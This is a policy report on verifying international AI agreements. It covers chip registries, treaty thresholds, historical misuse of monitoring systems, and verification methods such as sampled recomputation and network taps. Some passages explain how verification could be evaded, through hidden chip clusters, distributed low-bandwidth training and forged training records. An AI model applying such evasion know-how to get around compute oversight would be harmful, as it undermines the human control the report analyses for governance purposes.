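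Good records could make much of that searching unnecessary. The research group Epoch AI has traced the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for 10,000 clusters of 100. But if governments tracked every new chip from the factory, the hidden stock would stop growing, and it would lose value as its chips aged. Starting a chip registry early could therefore reduce the pressure for intrusive searches later. The registry Congress is considering would help only partly, because it would cover only exported American chips.

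### Training across many sites

A developer can also avoid a large cluster in one place by splitting training across sites. In low-bandwidth training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, rather than sharing results after each one, and then sends the others a summary of what changed. The sites combine these changes and continue. This usually wastes some computing power, but the method can work over connections thousands of times slower than those inside a data center.

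Ten sites with 100 chips each could do roughly the work of one site with 1,000, and each would be as hard to find as any other container-sized facility. A cloud provider's workload classifier might also miss the part of a training run that uses the provider's chips. The sites still have to exchange data regularly, which could reveal them, but only to an observer with access to internet traffic. Looking for that pattern everywhere would mean monitoring many people who have nothing to do with AI.

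Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs and CPUs (general-purpose processors) out of their analysis and say that further research must determine whether these could be used to break an agreement. They expect better hardware and low-bandwidth training to make consumer chips more useful. If a gaming card ran at a tenth of the speed of the example's chip, sixfold yearly gains would let it do the same job in the same time only about 15 months later. With threefold gains, the delay would be about two years.

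A gaming card also has much less memory than a data-center chip, home internet connections are slow, and volunteers switch their computers off. These problems make home computers a poor choice for frontier training today, but chip tracking may not always be enough. If ordinary graphics cards became good enough for frontier training, the narrow supply chain for AI chips would no longer help, and governments would have to monitor consumer products or give up on verifying agreements by tracking compute.

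### A demanding case: MIRI's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers advanced AI a likely cause of human extinction, has drafted a treaty that is meant to address this problem. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) aim to stop the development of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They propose a halt, led by the United States and China, that could last for decades.

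| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² operations | No approval or oversight |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Advance approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned, with possible exceptions for safe uses |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Owning a cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

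These limits are very strict. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, three other proposals would ban training only above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations. MIRI chose 10²⁴ because that was slightly below the size of training runs near the frontier in August 2025 and left a margin for better algorithms.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few people would break the cluster rule with a home computer. MIRI calculates that such a cluster could perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. This assumes lower-precision arithmetic, which makes each chip about 2.5 times as fast as the one in the earlier examples. But 24 clusters of this size could reach 10²⁴ in a month if they cooperated perfectly. The draft therefore counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, wherever they are, though someone would still have to discover that they were working together.

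#### Monitoring the chips

Each country would have 120 days to move its larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of their chips, listing location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction. Owners of small clusters above the limit might have to move their chips to a larger data center and use them remotely.

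The declared facilities would be monitored continuously, at first with inspectors on site. Other possible methods include cameras, power and network measurements, and remote shutdown. A developer planning a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to give the treaty's technical staff supervised access to all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. No export-control rule gives Chinese officials anything like this access to American companies.

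This monitoring of AI development is broad, but it doesn't cover ordinary computers, and MIRI wants them to stay exempt. MIRI warns that consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithms kept improving, and says that monitoring them might be impossible and is "certainly not morally desirable".

#### Monitoring the researchers

MIRI's solution is to stop the algorithms from improving. The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict work on more efficient AI chips and on distributed training that could happen outside monitored facilities. Countries could not allow anyone to fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

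To enforce this, governments would have to watch people as well as machines. MIRI suggests that American and Chinese officials interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside high-risk organizations. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, which is far fewer than the number who own computers. But this monitoring would intrude on each researcher much more than counting chips would, and it would restrict what scientists may say to each other.

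Whether ordinary computers stay outside the system depends largely on whether this ban works. If it failed completely, an ability that now needs 10²⁴ operations would fall below the treaty's monitoring threshold in about four years if the number of operations needed fell to a third each year, and in under three years if it fell to a sixth. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

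The findings of Gundlach and colleagues give MIRI some grounds for hope. If the most important improvements show their value only in large training runs, researchers will struggle to find them when large runs are illegal. But someone could still work out a good idea on paper, and a government could run a secret research program without building a data center.

AI systems that do research pose a greater difficulty. MIRI's draft allows people to keep using existing models, partly because those of August 2025 did not seem able to contribute much to creating superintelligence. That judgment is now out of date, since AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Inspectors might therefore have to check what people ask permitted models to do, as well as whether anyone is training new ones. MIRI concedes that controls on inference would be more invasive. Such controls could expose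 users' questions and documents even if the number of monitored computers stayed the same.

### What could limit the spread?

Making the agreement temporary is the simplest way to limit monitoring, but an end date only delays its spread unless governments use the time to make superintelligence safe. A three-year treaty could expire before dangerous training fits on a handful of chips. MIRI thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough to solve the safety problem. If the problem remained unsolved, governments would face the same danger when the treaty expired, and creating it would take less compute. They would then have a strong reason to renew the treaty with lower thresholds.

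Governments could also regulate only the most capable systems at any given time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold per year. A rule for the ten largest runs would therefore keep applying to enormous data centers, even as older abilities became cheap. Because compute is an imperfect guide to ability, as Kaplan's disclosure shows, the rule might also have to name particular developers or require tests of their models. This would limit monitoring, but it would control only who gets a new ability first and would not stop others from getting it later. That may be enough if the aim is to give governments early warning or keep one country from gaining a sudden military lead. It would not satisfy MIRI, which wants to prevent superintelligence altogether.

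Running an AI system at scale also takes a lot of computing power, even if training it took little. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and performs two operations per weight for each word fragment it produces. One of the example's chips could produce at most 2,000 fragments per second. A million copies of the model, each producing 50 per second, would need 25,000 chips, enough to fill a large data center. A single copy would use a fortieth of one chip's computing capacity, though it might need two chips to fit in memory.

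Some dangers, such as an automated research workforce, require running huge numbers of copies of a model, so monitoring can stay limited to large facilities for longer. More efficient models and faster chips will gradually reduce the number of chips needed, so this partly just postpones wider monitoring. Monitoring only large facilities offers little protection against a danger that one copy could cause, such as giving a terrorist a workable design for a biological weapon. Someone might also copy the weights of a dangerous model, in which case no limit on training would help.

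Better defenses could remove the reason for monitoring small computers. New abilities usually appear first at companies with a lot of computing power, so society gets some warning before they reach smaller machines. In the earlier example, it would take five years with sixfold gains, or eight with threefold gains, before one chip was enough. If developers used that time to repair the software flaws that a new model could exploit, the same ability would matter much less once it reached home computers.

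MIRI doubts that defenders would always be ready in time. Attackers might have a dangerous system before everyone had repaired their software, and some biological weapons may be too difficult to defend against at any reasonable cost. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of attack nobody had prepared for. These objections are strongest for the extreme dangers that MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a more general case for universal surveillance when no adequate defense exists. The objections are weaker for ordinary hacking and fraud, where defenders can use the same AI systems as attackers and don't need to monitor every computer.

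## Have systems like this been repurposed before?

Repurposing a monitoring system means using it for something other than what it was built or authorized for. This has happened with weapons inspections and bank records, and foreign hackers have done it with American wiretap systems. Some second uses are harmless. For example, a network built to detect secret nuclear tests now helps warn coastal towns of tsunamis.

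### Weapons inspectors and American spies

The closest precedent for a treaty inspectorate going wrong is the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), which the Security Council set up in 1991 after the Gulf War. According to TIME, its mission was to verify that Iraq had destroyed its remaining missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. Iraq hid what it could and often knew where the inspectors would go next, so they began eavesdropping on the people responsible for the concealment.

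A news story reposted by the Campaign Against Sanctions on Iraq traces the idea to Scott Ritter, an American inspector who asked Israeli intelligence for commercial radio scanners and recorders in 1995. UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, approved the "special collection missions" in 1996. According to a press report archived by Global Policy Forum, the United States also supplied eavesdropping equipment, and the operation began that February.

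At this stage the eavesdropping arguably still served UNSCOM's purpose. But the security services that hid Iraq's weapons also protected Saddam Hussein, so recordings of their radio traffic were valuable to anyone trying to find him. Ekeus recognized the problem and says he raised it with members of the Security Council in early 1997. UNSCOM also depended on friendly governments to decode and translate much of what it recorded, so those governments had those recordings.

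American control then increased. TIME reports that in March 1998 a specially trained officer from the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency entered Iraq with an UNSCOM team. The details are uncertain because the first press accounts hardly agreed on which agencies were involved or what they did. An article posted by the Federation of American Scientists (1999) notes that the New York Times described a single CIA spy setting up an automated listening device, while TIME described several military intelligence officers planting bugs.

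The public found out on January 6, 1999, when the Washington Post and the Boston Globe published reports based on sources in the office of UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan. According to the Arms Control Association's summary of those reports, the United States had used UNSCOM's work to learn about Saddam's security services, and the information helped it choose targets for the December 1998 air strikes. American officials told TIME that they had spied only to help the inspectors.

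That defense does not fit a second operation, which the Post described on March 2. UNSCOM had equipment in Iraq that relayed pictures from cameras at monitored sites. According to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, the American technicians who installed and ran the equipment hid antennas in it to intercept microwave messages between Iraqi commanders. UNSCOM did not know about the antennas, and the messages had nothing to do with banned weapons. The Post's article, quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, says the infiltration lasted three years.

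UNSCOM had left Iraq just before the December strikes, and Iraq refused to let it return. The Security Council created a replacement, UNMOVIC, a year later, with France, Russia and China abstaining, according to the Washington Institute. The UN employed UNMOVIC's inspectors directly, whereas many of UNSCOM's had been on loan from governments, which paid them.

### Bank records after September 11

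SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. Each message can contain the names of the sender and the recipient, their account numbers and the amount. SWIFT kept copies of the messages in both Europe and the United States as a backup, and the American copies were subject to American law.

Soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US Treasury began using administrative subpoenas to get records from SWIFT, which it could search for signs of terrorist financing. SWIFT could not easily pick out individual messages, so it handed over large batches for the Treasury to search. SWIFT negotiated protections, including the right for its representatives to watch the searches and stop them.

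The New York Times and other newspapers revealed the program in June 2006, nearly five years after it began. Belgium's privacy commission then concluded that SWIFT had broken data-protection law. SWIFT reorganized its storage so that messages sent within Europe stayed there, and from 2010 the US government needed the European Union's agreement to get them.

The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010 and approved a stricter one in July. American analysts may now search for a person only if they already have reason to suspect a link to terrorism. They may not look for patterns across the whole collection, and must delete unused messages after five years. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks each request for data, and an overseer appointed by the EU can block searches.

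Joint review teams also check the safeguards regularly. Their members include officials from the European Commission and the US Treasury and representatives of two European data-protection authorities, according to EU Monitor. The sixth review covered the three years to November 2021. Agence Europe's *Terrorist Finance Tracking, Commission “broadly” satisfied with EU-US agreement* reports that the program contributed to more than 58,000 investigative leads from 2019 to 2021, or about 50 a day. But a lead can prove worthless, and the Commission relied on information from the Treasury and Europol, which both use the program.

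Europol was supposed to check the American requests, but its data-protection supervisors reported in 2011 that the requests were too vague to assess properly. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 then suggested that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had separate, secret access to SWIFT's traffic. The European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the Commission kept it in force.

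European governments came to value this second use, so it wasn't simply abuse. It is still worrying that the searches began in 2001 and the detailed public limits came only in 2010. Nvidia is in a similar position to SWIFT because it is within reach of American agencies, which can demand the records it already holds about foreign customers.

### Wiretap systems and Salt Typhoon

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 requires American telephone companies to build their networks so that police with a court order can tap a particular customer. In 2005, regulators extended it to broadband providers and many internet telephone services. To carry out the orders, a company needs a record of which customers the police are watching and equipment that can copy those customers' calls.

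Hackers known as Salt Typhoon, whom US officials link to the Chinese government, broke into several of these systems. The Wall Street Journal reported the breach in October 2024. According to TechTarget, the authorities had at first said little more than that they were investigating unauthorized access.

In a joint statement with the FBI on November 13, CISA (2024), the US government's cybersecurity agency, said that the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. They had also copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks* (2025) reports that the hacks affected at least nine American telecom companies, and that the hackers breached several companies' "lawful intercept" systems,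 which hold wiretap requests. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of those requests to learn which of its agents the FBI had discovered.

It is less clear whether the hackers used the wiretap equipment to listen to calls. The Record reports that they intercepted audio and text in some cases, but they were deep inside the companies' networks and may have had other ways of intercepting them. American officials believed the hackers probably still had access months after the investigation began. In August 2025, CISA (2025) and its partners warned of related intrusions around the world, which were meant to give Chinese hackers persistent access to networks.

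Congress had required the wiretap systems, but no American official approved this second use. Similarly, in 2004 and 2005, intruders activated wiretap software in Vodafone Greece's exchanges and listened to about 100 people, including the prime minister. The software had come with an upgrade, and Vodafone was not using it.

### The Clipper chip

The Clipper chip was an encryption chip for telephones, designed by the NSA and announced by the Clinton administration in April 1993. It would have scrambled calls to protect them from ordinary eavesdroppers, while letting the government unscramble them with legal authorization. Each chip had its own key, which the government would split between two agencies. Before each call, the chip sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Investigators could use it to identify the chip, request both halves of the chip's key and recover the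 key to that conversation.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around this. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to test whether the access field was genuine, so a random fake had one chance in 65,536 of passing. Blaze calculated that a computer would need about 42 minutes on average to find a fake that passed. A caller could then use the NSA's strong encryption while sending investigators a useless field.

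Blaze's attack helped users lock the government out. It did not let outsiders listen in, though later accounts often get this wrong. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, for example, describes the flaw as one that gave unauthorized access through the backdoor. There was a real danger that someone would steal the stored keys, but that was a separate objection.

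Only one commercial phone ever included the Clipper chip, according to the Center, and political support collapsed. Clipper's history shows that a compulsory or semi-official access function can fail because customers don't trust it, even before anyone misuses it. It doesn't show how officials would have used a working system.

### Systems that kept closer to their purpose

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Its inspectors count the material, seal containers and install tamper-evident cameras. Traditional safeguards concentrated on material and places that countries had declared.

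Inspections this narrow missed the secret weapons program that Iraq pursued before 1991, partly at the Tuwaitha research center, which IAEA inspectors visited regularly. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information, wider access and the right to take environmental samples. More than 140 countries have accepted it. Monitoring thus expanded considerably, but it did so openly and required the consent of the countries under inspection.

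The agency has been accused of spying. Iran says the agency leaked information that endangered Iranian scientists and nuclear sites, which the agency denies. After Israel and the United States bombed those sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation. A government that believes inspectors are helping its enemies can cut off their access, even if that belief is false.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 addresses the fear of spying in more detail. Under its "managed access" rules, a country facing a challenge inspection (one requested by another government) can negotiate what inspectors see. It can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, shut down computers, and limit inspectors to a few rooms that they choose at random. Inspectors can also run their chemical analyzers in a "blinded" mode that searches for listed chemicals without revealing what else is in the sample.

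However, in the convention's first 25 years, no government requested a challenge inspection, its strongest tool. Syria joined in 2013 and declared a chemical arsenal, but investigators later found that its air force had used sarin in 2017. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian intelligence officers after catching them with hacking equipment outside the inspectorate's headquarters.

The network that monitors nuclear tests has had the most benign second uses. It is planned to have 321 stations, which either detect the waves that explosions send through the ground, the oceans and the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles. Every country that has signed the test-ban treaty can get the data. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004 killed more than 220,000 people, member states agreed to share data with tsunami warning centers, at first as a trial and later under formal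 agreements. Scientists have also used the network's data to track radioactive material from the Fukushima accident and to study whales.

Host countries run the stations that monitor for nuclear tests under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, so they can easily withhold data. In August 2019, several Russian stations stopped transmitting shortly after a deadly explosion at a missile test site in northern Russia. The treaty has also never entered into force, so nobody can demand an on-site inspection.

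### What separated the cases

The test-ban network is hard to abuse partly because its instruments, such as seismometers, collect so little about people. SWIFT's messages and the wiretap systems, by contrast, contained the kind of information a spy would want. But keeping content out of a system is not enough to prevent abuse. A list of wiretap targets is valuable even without any recorded calls. If the 1999 reports are right, UNSCOM's recordings were useful to American bombers partly because they helped show how Saddam's security services worked.

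Sharing data widely also reduces the temptation to repurpose it. When more than 180 countries can receive the same seismic readings, none gains a private advantage by using them for something else. By contrast, the Treasury held SWIFT's batches itself, and UNSCOM had to rely on a few governments to interpret its recordings, which let those governments learn things that other members of the Security Council could not.

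Control of the equipment mattered most in UNSCOM's case. American technicians could hide antennas in the relay system because they installed and maintained it, and nobody from another country checked their work. Salt Typhoon achieved a similar result by breaking in from outside, so a rival government may be able to use a monitoring system without any official role in it.

Legal limits have a mixed record. The hidden antennas were outside UNSCOM's mandate, and breaking into a wiretap system is a crime, but both happened anyway. The SWIFT agreement did narrow an existing program, with the help of outsiders who could inspect or block searches. Bans seem to work much better when someone other than the user of the data can check compliance.

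Those checks are rare. The UNSCOM spying went on for about three years before the press exposed it, and the SWIFT searches for nearly five. In both cases, and again with Salt Typhoon, most of the public learned of it from newspapers before hearing from any official.

We can't tell from a few famous examples how often verification systems are repurposed. People remember UNSCOM because the spying came out, while many other systems may have done their jobs without anyone writing about them. Misuse that stayed secret would also look like a clean record, so the IAEA and the test-ban network may seem safer than they are. Causes are hard to isolate too. The test-ban network has narrow instruments, shared data and voluntary members, whereas UNSCOM imposed conditions on a defeated country. Nobody can tell from the test-ban network alone which of its features matters most.

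The cases are better evidence against sweeping assurances, because one counterexample is enough to refute them. The hidden antennas show that an international mandate does not always prevent spying, and the hacked wiretap system shows that people other than authorized officials can use a lawful access function.

### The same features in compute monitoring

The table compares the four instruments for monitoring compute on these features. It describes chip tracking and cloud customer identification as the United States now uses them, or proposes to, for export enforcement. It describes data-center monitoring as a future treaty might use it. The last column covers designs such as flexHEG.

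| Feature | Chip tracking | Cloud KYC | Data-center monitoring | On-chip mechanisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it reach content? | No, if it only measures delay | No, if it covers only identity and billing | Not with power meters; possibly with logs or inspectors | Yes, in the broadest designs |
| Who holds the raw data? | Nvidia or another operator; perhaps the Commerce Department | Cloud providers; Commerce gets some of it | The facility, the inspectors or both | The chip, and anyone it reports to |
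| Could one state alter the system? | Yes, the United States | Yes, by changing its rules | Less easily, if both sides check the equipment | Yes, unless several states must sign updates |
| Does the law bar other uses? | No general ban in the June 2026 amendment | Only in part | The treaty would have to | No law exists yet |
| Could outsiders detect misuse? | They can examine the signals, but not later searches of the data | Rarely | Partly, by inspecting devices and records | Only if they can verify the chip and its updates |

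Chip tracking does well on content and badly on nearly everything else. As in the SWIFT program before 2010, one government can compel the company that holds the records, and there is no foreign overseer. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence collects more than a location check needs. Nvidia launched it as an optional service, then said in November 2026 that it would require it for neoclouds outside the United States. Using the chip registry to verify a treaty, as Rehman hopes, would also be repurposing, though for a much better end than the antennas in Iraq served.

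Know-your-customer (KYC) rules for cloud computing are likely to produce the most information about people and companies. Similar duties already apply beyond cloud providers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says that licenses to sell certain chips to China require documentation of downstream users and measures to prevent unauthorized remote access. The Institute doubts that anyone can verify these users' intentions inside China, where shell companies can hide the real beneficiary. If officials respond by asking for more detail, they will learn more about honest customers but may still miss a well-hidden military buyer.

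UNSCOM's relay equipment is an uncomfortable precedent for data-center monitoring. A treaty could put power meters, cameras or network sensors inside the most valuable AI facilities in both countries, and some of these devices would have a legitimate reason to send signals out. A hidden microphone or radio receiver would be easier to miss among this equipment than in an empty room. Each side would want to take apart randomly chosen sample devices, and probably to run the installed ones under joint supervision.

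On-chip mechanisms carry the greatest risk because their reach is already broad and an update could change what they detect. Export control proposals also call for such mechanisms. The report from rebuilding.tech recommends a "High Security" certification for exported chips, intended partly to detect prohibited users, prohibited uses and restricted locations. It suggests metering that would detect violations without revealing sensitive data, but a later government could adapt a chip that recognizes one prohibited use to recognize another.

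### Is the Chip Security Act another Clipper chip?

Opponents of the 2025 Chip Security Act often compare it with Clipper. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a compulsory security mechanism could give attackers a way in. They might locate chips in government, military or business systems, or disable them. The Senate bill also required officials to study ways of modifying the functionality of illicitly acquired chips, which the Center saw as a step toward a kill switch.

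The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) also makes the comparison, mentioning Clipper and the NSA's PRISM program in its coverage of the act. It says Washington wanted Clipper in all electronic devices, which is an exaggeration because Clipper was a voluntary standard for telephone equipment. NVIDIA's post citing Clipper does not discuss location checks.

Supporters reply that a location check doesn't need to read anything. In its response to critics, the CAIS Action Fund says that Clipper required special hardware and gave the government a way to read private communications, whereas ping-based verification could be delivered as a software update and could not reveal what a chip is computing. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* argues that a delay-based check can confirm a location without sending additional data.

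Location checks do differ from Clipper in their basic method. A thief who got Clipper's stored keys could have used them to listen to calls. The key in a location check only signs a random number. Stealing it would let someone make a smuggled chip appear to be in Malaysia, but not read the chip's data. Clipper was also meant for Americans' own telephone calls, while the June amendment exempts chips inside the United States.

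A flaw in the program that answers the pings might still let an attacker into the machine, even if the program itself has no access to the customer's work. The exemption for American data centers would give them little protection if Nvidia used the same firmware everywhere. How serious the risk is depends on the code and its permissions, so it can't be judged from Clipper or the act's general wording.

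The act does not ban backdoors or kill switches, although the CAIS Action Fund says that it "explicitly forbids" them. Huizenga's text says only that nothing in the section may be construed to direct Commerce to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Commerce keeps its other legal powers.

The June text is, however, more cautious than the bill the Center criticized. It no longer asks officials to study how to modify illicitly acquired chips. It does ask them to examine methods of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation", and these could include more than location checks. But officials must also assess whether each method would introduce new vulnerabilities, and prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

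The act is in a much stronger political position than Clipper was. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0, according to the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *UNANIMOUS*. Foreign buyers would be subject to the mechanism, but they have no vote in Congress and cannot easily refuse it while American chips remain the best available.

The registry resembles SWIFT and the wiretap systems more than Clipper, because a central list of chips and their users would be useful to other agencies and attractive to foreign hackers. The amendment applies the confidentiality rules in existing export law, which protect companies' information from public release but do not limit the registry's use to catching smugglers. The amendment also gives no outside overseer the power to see how officials search the registry.

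## Can compliance be proved without exposing what is computed?

To prevent misuse of private information, researchers have designed checks that would give a verifier only a short answer, such as whether a data center stayed within an agreed limit. The code, the model and the users' questions would stay with their owners.

Most of these designs are for treaties. A government that fears that foreign inspectors will steal its companies' models can refuse to sign until it gets this kind of protection, but a neocloud in Malaysia that needs American chips has much less bargaining power.

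### Six layers of verification

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper, Mauricio Baker of RAND and colleagues describe a process in which a government first declares its large AI facilities and what they are being used for. The verifier then has to establish that the declarations are accurate, that the declared work follows the rules, and that nobody is secretly doing large-scale work, defined as using thousands of AI chips for several months. They set this threshold high partly because a much lower one could intrude on consumer hardware.

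One proposal has six layers of verification. Each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so if all six were used together, a cheater would have to defeat every one.

| Layer | Raw information it touches | What the verifier should receive |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Potentially everything, including code, model weights, training data and users' questions | Signed certificates or test results |
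| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Whether the traffic fits the declared work |
| Analog sensors, with recomputation | Power draw, temperature and electromagnetic signals, plus the code, data and weights needed to rerun samples | Whether the declared work is genuine and accounts for the chips' activity |
| Whistleblower programs | What employees know about their employer's work | Reports of violations, within an agreed scope |
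| Staff interviews | Employees' answers | Answers to questions within an agreed scope |
| National intelligence | Anything an agency can get from informants, intercepted messages or hacking | No agreed limit |

A power meter can't verify much alone, though it looks like the most private of these instruments. An AI chip's utilization can be anywhere from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, and power draw is only a rough guide to how many operations the chip performed. The verifier also needs a declaration to compare with the readings, and has to rerun samples of the declared work to check that it is genuine. Those reruns require models and data, which metering alone does not.

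The layers that rely on people intrude in other ways. Under the whistleblower program Baker and colleagues describe, a company would regularly send employees to private meetings at the verifier's office. All visits would last the same amount of time, so the employer could not tell who had reported something. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing them because governments could abuse them. The intelligence layer has no privacy protection. Two countries could use excellent cryptography in their data centers and still hack each other's laboratories.

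Several layers also depend on someone keeping records that the verifier can check later. These may include users' questions, which can contain medical details or state secrets. Some AI companies now offer customers a "zero data retention" option, which would conflict with a duty to keep records. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the data for only a few days, storing a random sample, exempting small customers or letting large ones hold their own records. They estimate that storage would add around 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running a large model, so cost would not stop anyone from keeping everything.

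### Committing, sampling and recomputing

The technical layers would get much of their privacy from a method that involves rerunning parts of a training run. Yonadav Shavit proposed it for AI agreements in the 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Proof-of-learning, a technique Jia and colleagues published in 2021, also involved such reruns.

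The method relies on hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing a single comma in the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backward from the hash to the file. A person who hands over a hash has therefore committed to the file's contents without showing them. (If a file is short enough to guess, its owner can add random characters before hashing it, so that nobody can test guesses against the hash.)

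For a training run, the method works like this:

1. The prover keeps a record. It saves snapshots of the model's weights at intervals, along with the code and data that turned each snapshot into the next.
2. The prover calculates a hash of each part of the record and gives the verifier the hashes, but not the files.
3. The verifier picks parts of the record at random. It does this only after receiving the hashes, so the prover can't go back and correct the parts it chose.
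4. The prover supplies the chosen files to a protected facility. Computers there confirm that the files match the hashes, repeat the training from one snapshot, and see whether they arrive at the next.
5. A pass or a fail leaves the facility, and nothing else does.

Both sides have to trust the protected facility, for different reasons. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply and guard the computers, so that it can trust the results. The prover would control the space around them, limit their outside connections and make sure nobody leaves with a storage device. Chemical weapons inspectors use "blinded" analyzers on the same principle.

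#### How many samples are enough?

Suppose that 1 percent of the records are false. Each record the verifier picks has a 99 percent chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 300 checks miss is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The verifier therefore has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. That chance is almost the same whether the prover has a hundred thousand records or a hundred billion.

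Rarer cheating takes more checks to find. If only 0.1 percent of the records are false, 300 checks will find one about 26 percent of the time, and the verifier needs about 3,000 to get back to 95 percent. The verifier can spread these checks over several audits. A prover that falsified 0.1 percent of its records every day would have the same 95 percent chance of being caught after ten daily audits of 300 checks each.

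The amount of computing needed for checking depends on how many snapshots the developer saves. If a training run of 10²⁶ operations has 10,000 snapshots, rerunning 300 of the intervals between them would repeat 3 percent of the run, which would keep 100 of the chips in the earlier examples busy for more than two years. With a million snapshots, 300 checks would take those chips about nine days, but the developer would have to store a hundred times as many snapshots.

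#### What recomputation can miss

A sample can only come from what the prover recorded. To find work that was left out, the verifier still needs compute accounting.

The prover might also forge a record that passes. It could join pieces of two different training runs, or write code that appears to train a model but copies in weights from a hidden file. The verifier can make this harder by requiring the prover to start from random weights and to train on the data in a random order that the prover did not choose. It can also test whether each snapshot shows signs of memorizing the data it was just trained on, as normally happens in training. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers have tested these defenses only in limited experiments. The random order also doesn't work for some reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own data during training.

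Even an honest record may not exactly match the result the verifier gets by repeating the computation. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Chips often vary the order to save time, and the differences can grow over a long computation. The prover can avoid the problem by using methods that always give the same result, or by recording enough detail for the verifier to reproduce the rounding.

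### MIRI's network taps and isolated auditing

MIRI, which drafted the strict treaty described earlier, published a more detailed plan for this kind of monitoring in 2026. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that two rival governments could add to existing data centers without designing new AI chips. The paper is a working draft, and Cankaya asks experts to point out its mistakes.

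Cankaya's system separates collecting evidence from examining it. Network taps would sit on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. Each tap would calculate hashes of all the traffic and send only those to the verifier. The prover would store the traffic and recalculate the hashes to confirm that the tap was sending nothing else. Telephone companies already use network taps to carry out wiretap orders, but these taps would have no software for an attacker to alter and would never send out the traffic they copied.

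Suppose someone asks a chatbot a question. The question and answer pass the tap in a stream of other data, and the tap does not identify them as a conversation. Months later, the verifier happens to pick the hashes that cover them. The prover then feeds the stored traffic into an isolated auditing room in the same data center.

The room contains three small groups of computers. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each group reassembles the conversation, reruns the model and checks that the answer is the same. It then checks whether the conversation followed the treaty's rules, for example by using an approved model. The room releases a verdict only if all three groups agree.

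Cankaya uses three groups because rival governments have never managed to build a complex computer that they both trust. Arms control researchers have tried for three decades and have not got beyond extremely simple circuits. With this design, each government can rely on its own computers and compare the results. Both governments need to closely inspect only the simple parts, such as a splitter, which uses two touching glass fibers to copy a light signal.

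The verifier's computers might still leak secrets, perhaps through the exact timing of their messages. The prover would receive each message, remove any irregularities that could carry secrets, and send it on. The verifier would get a copy of the forwarded message to confirm that the prover had not altered it. A computer could also leak one bit of information by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the two sides would investigate if disagreements became too frequent.

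Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. It would need guards, cameras and shielding to stop data from bypassing the taps. Monitoring a chatbot would be easier than monitoring training, because a chatbot can run on groups of a few hundred chips, while a training cluster exchanges enormous amounts of data internally.

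The system protects the prover's secrets better than it protects users' privacy. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies every run of a model, so that the verifier can check for almost any violation. The forbidden uses might include fraud and covert influence campaigns, and AI programs in the auditing room would look for them by reading what people had written. A foreign government's computer might analyze the conversation in the example, although no foreign official would see it.

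### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could make the auditing room unnecessary. It is a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. A developer could use one to prove that a particular model produced a particular answer, without showing anyone the model's weights.

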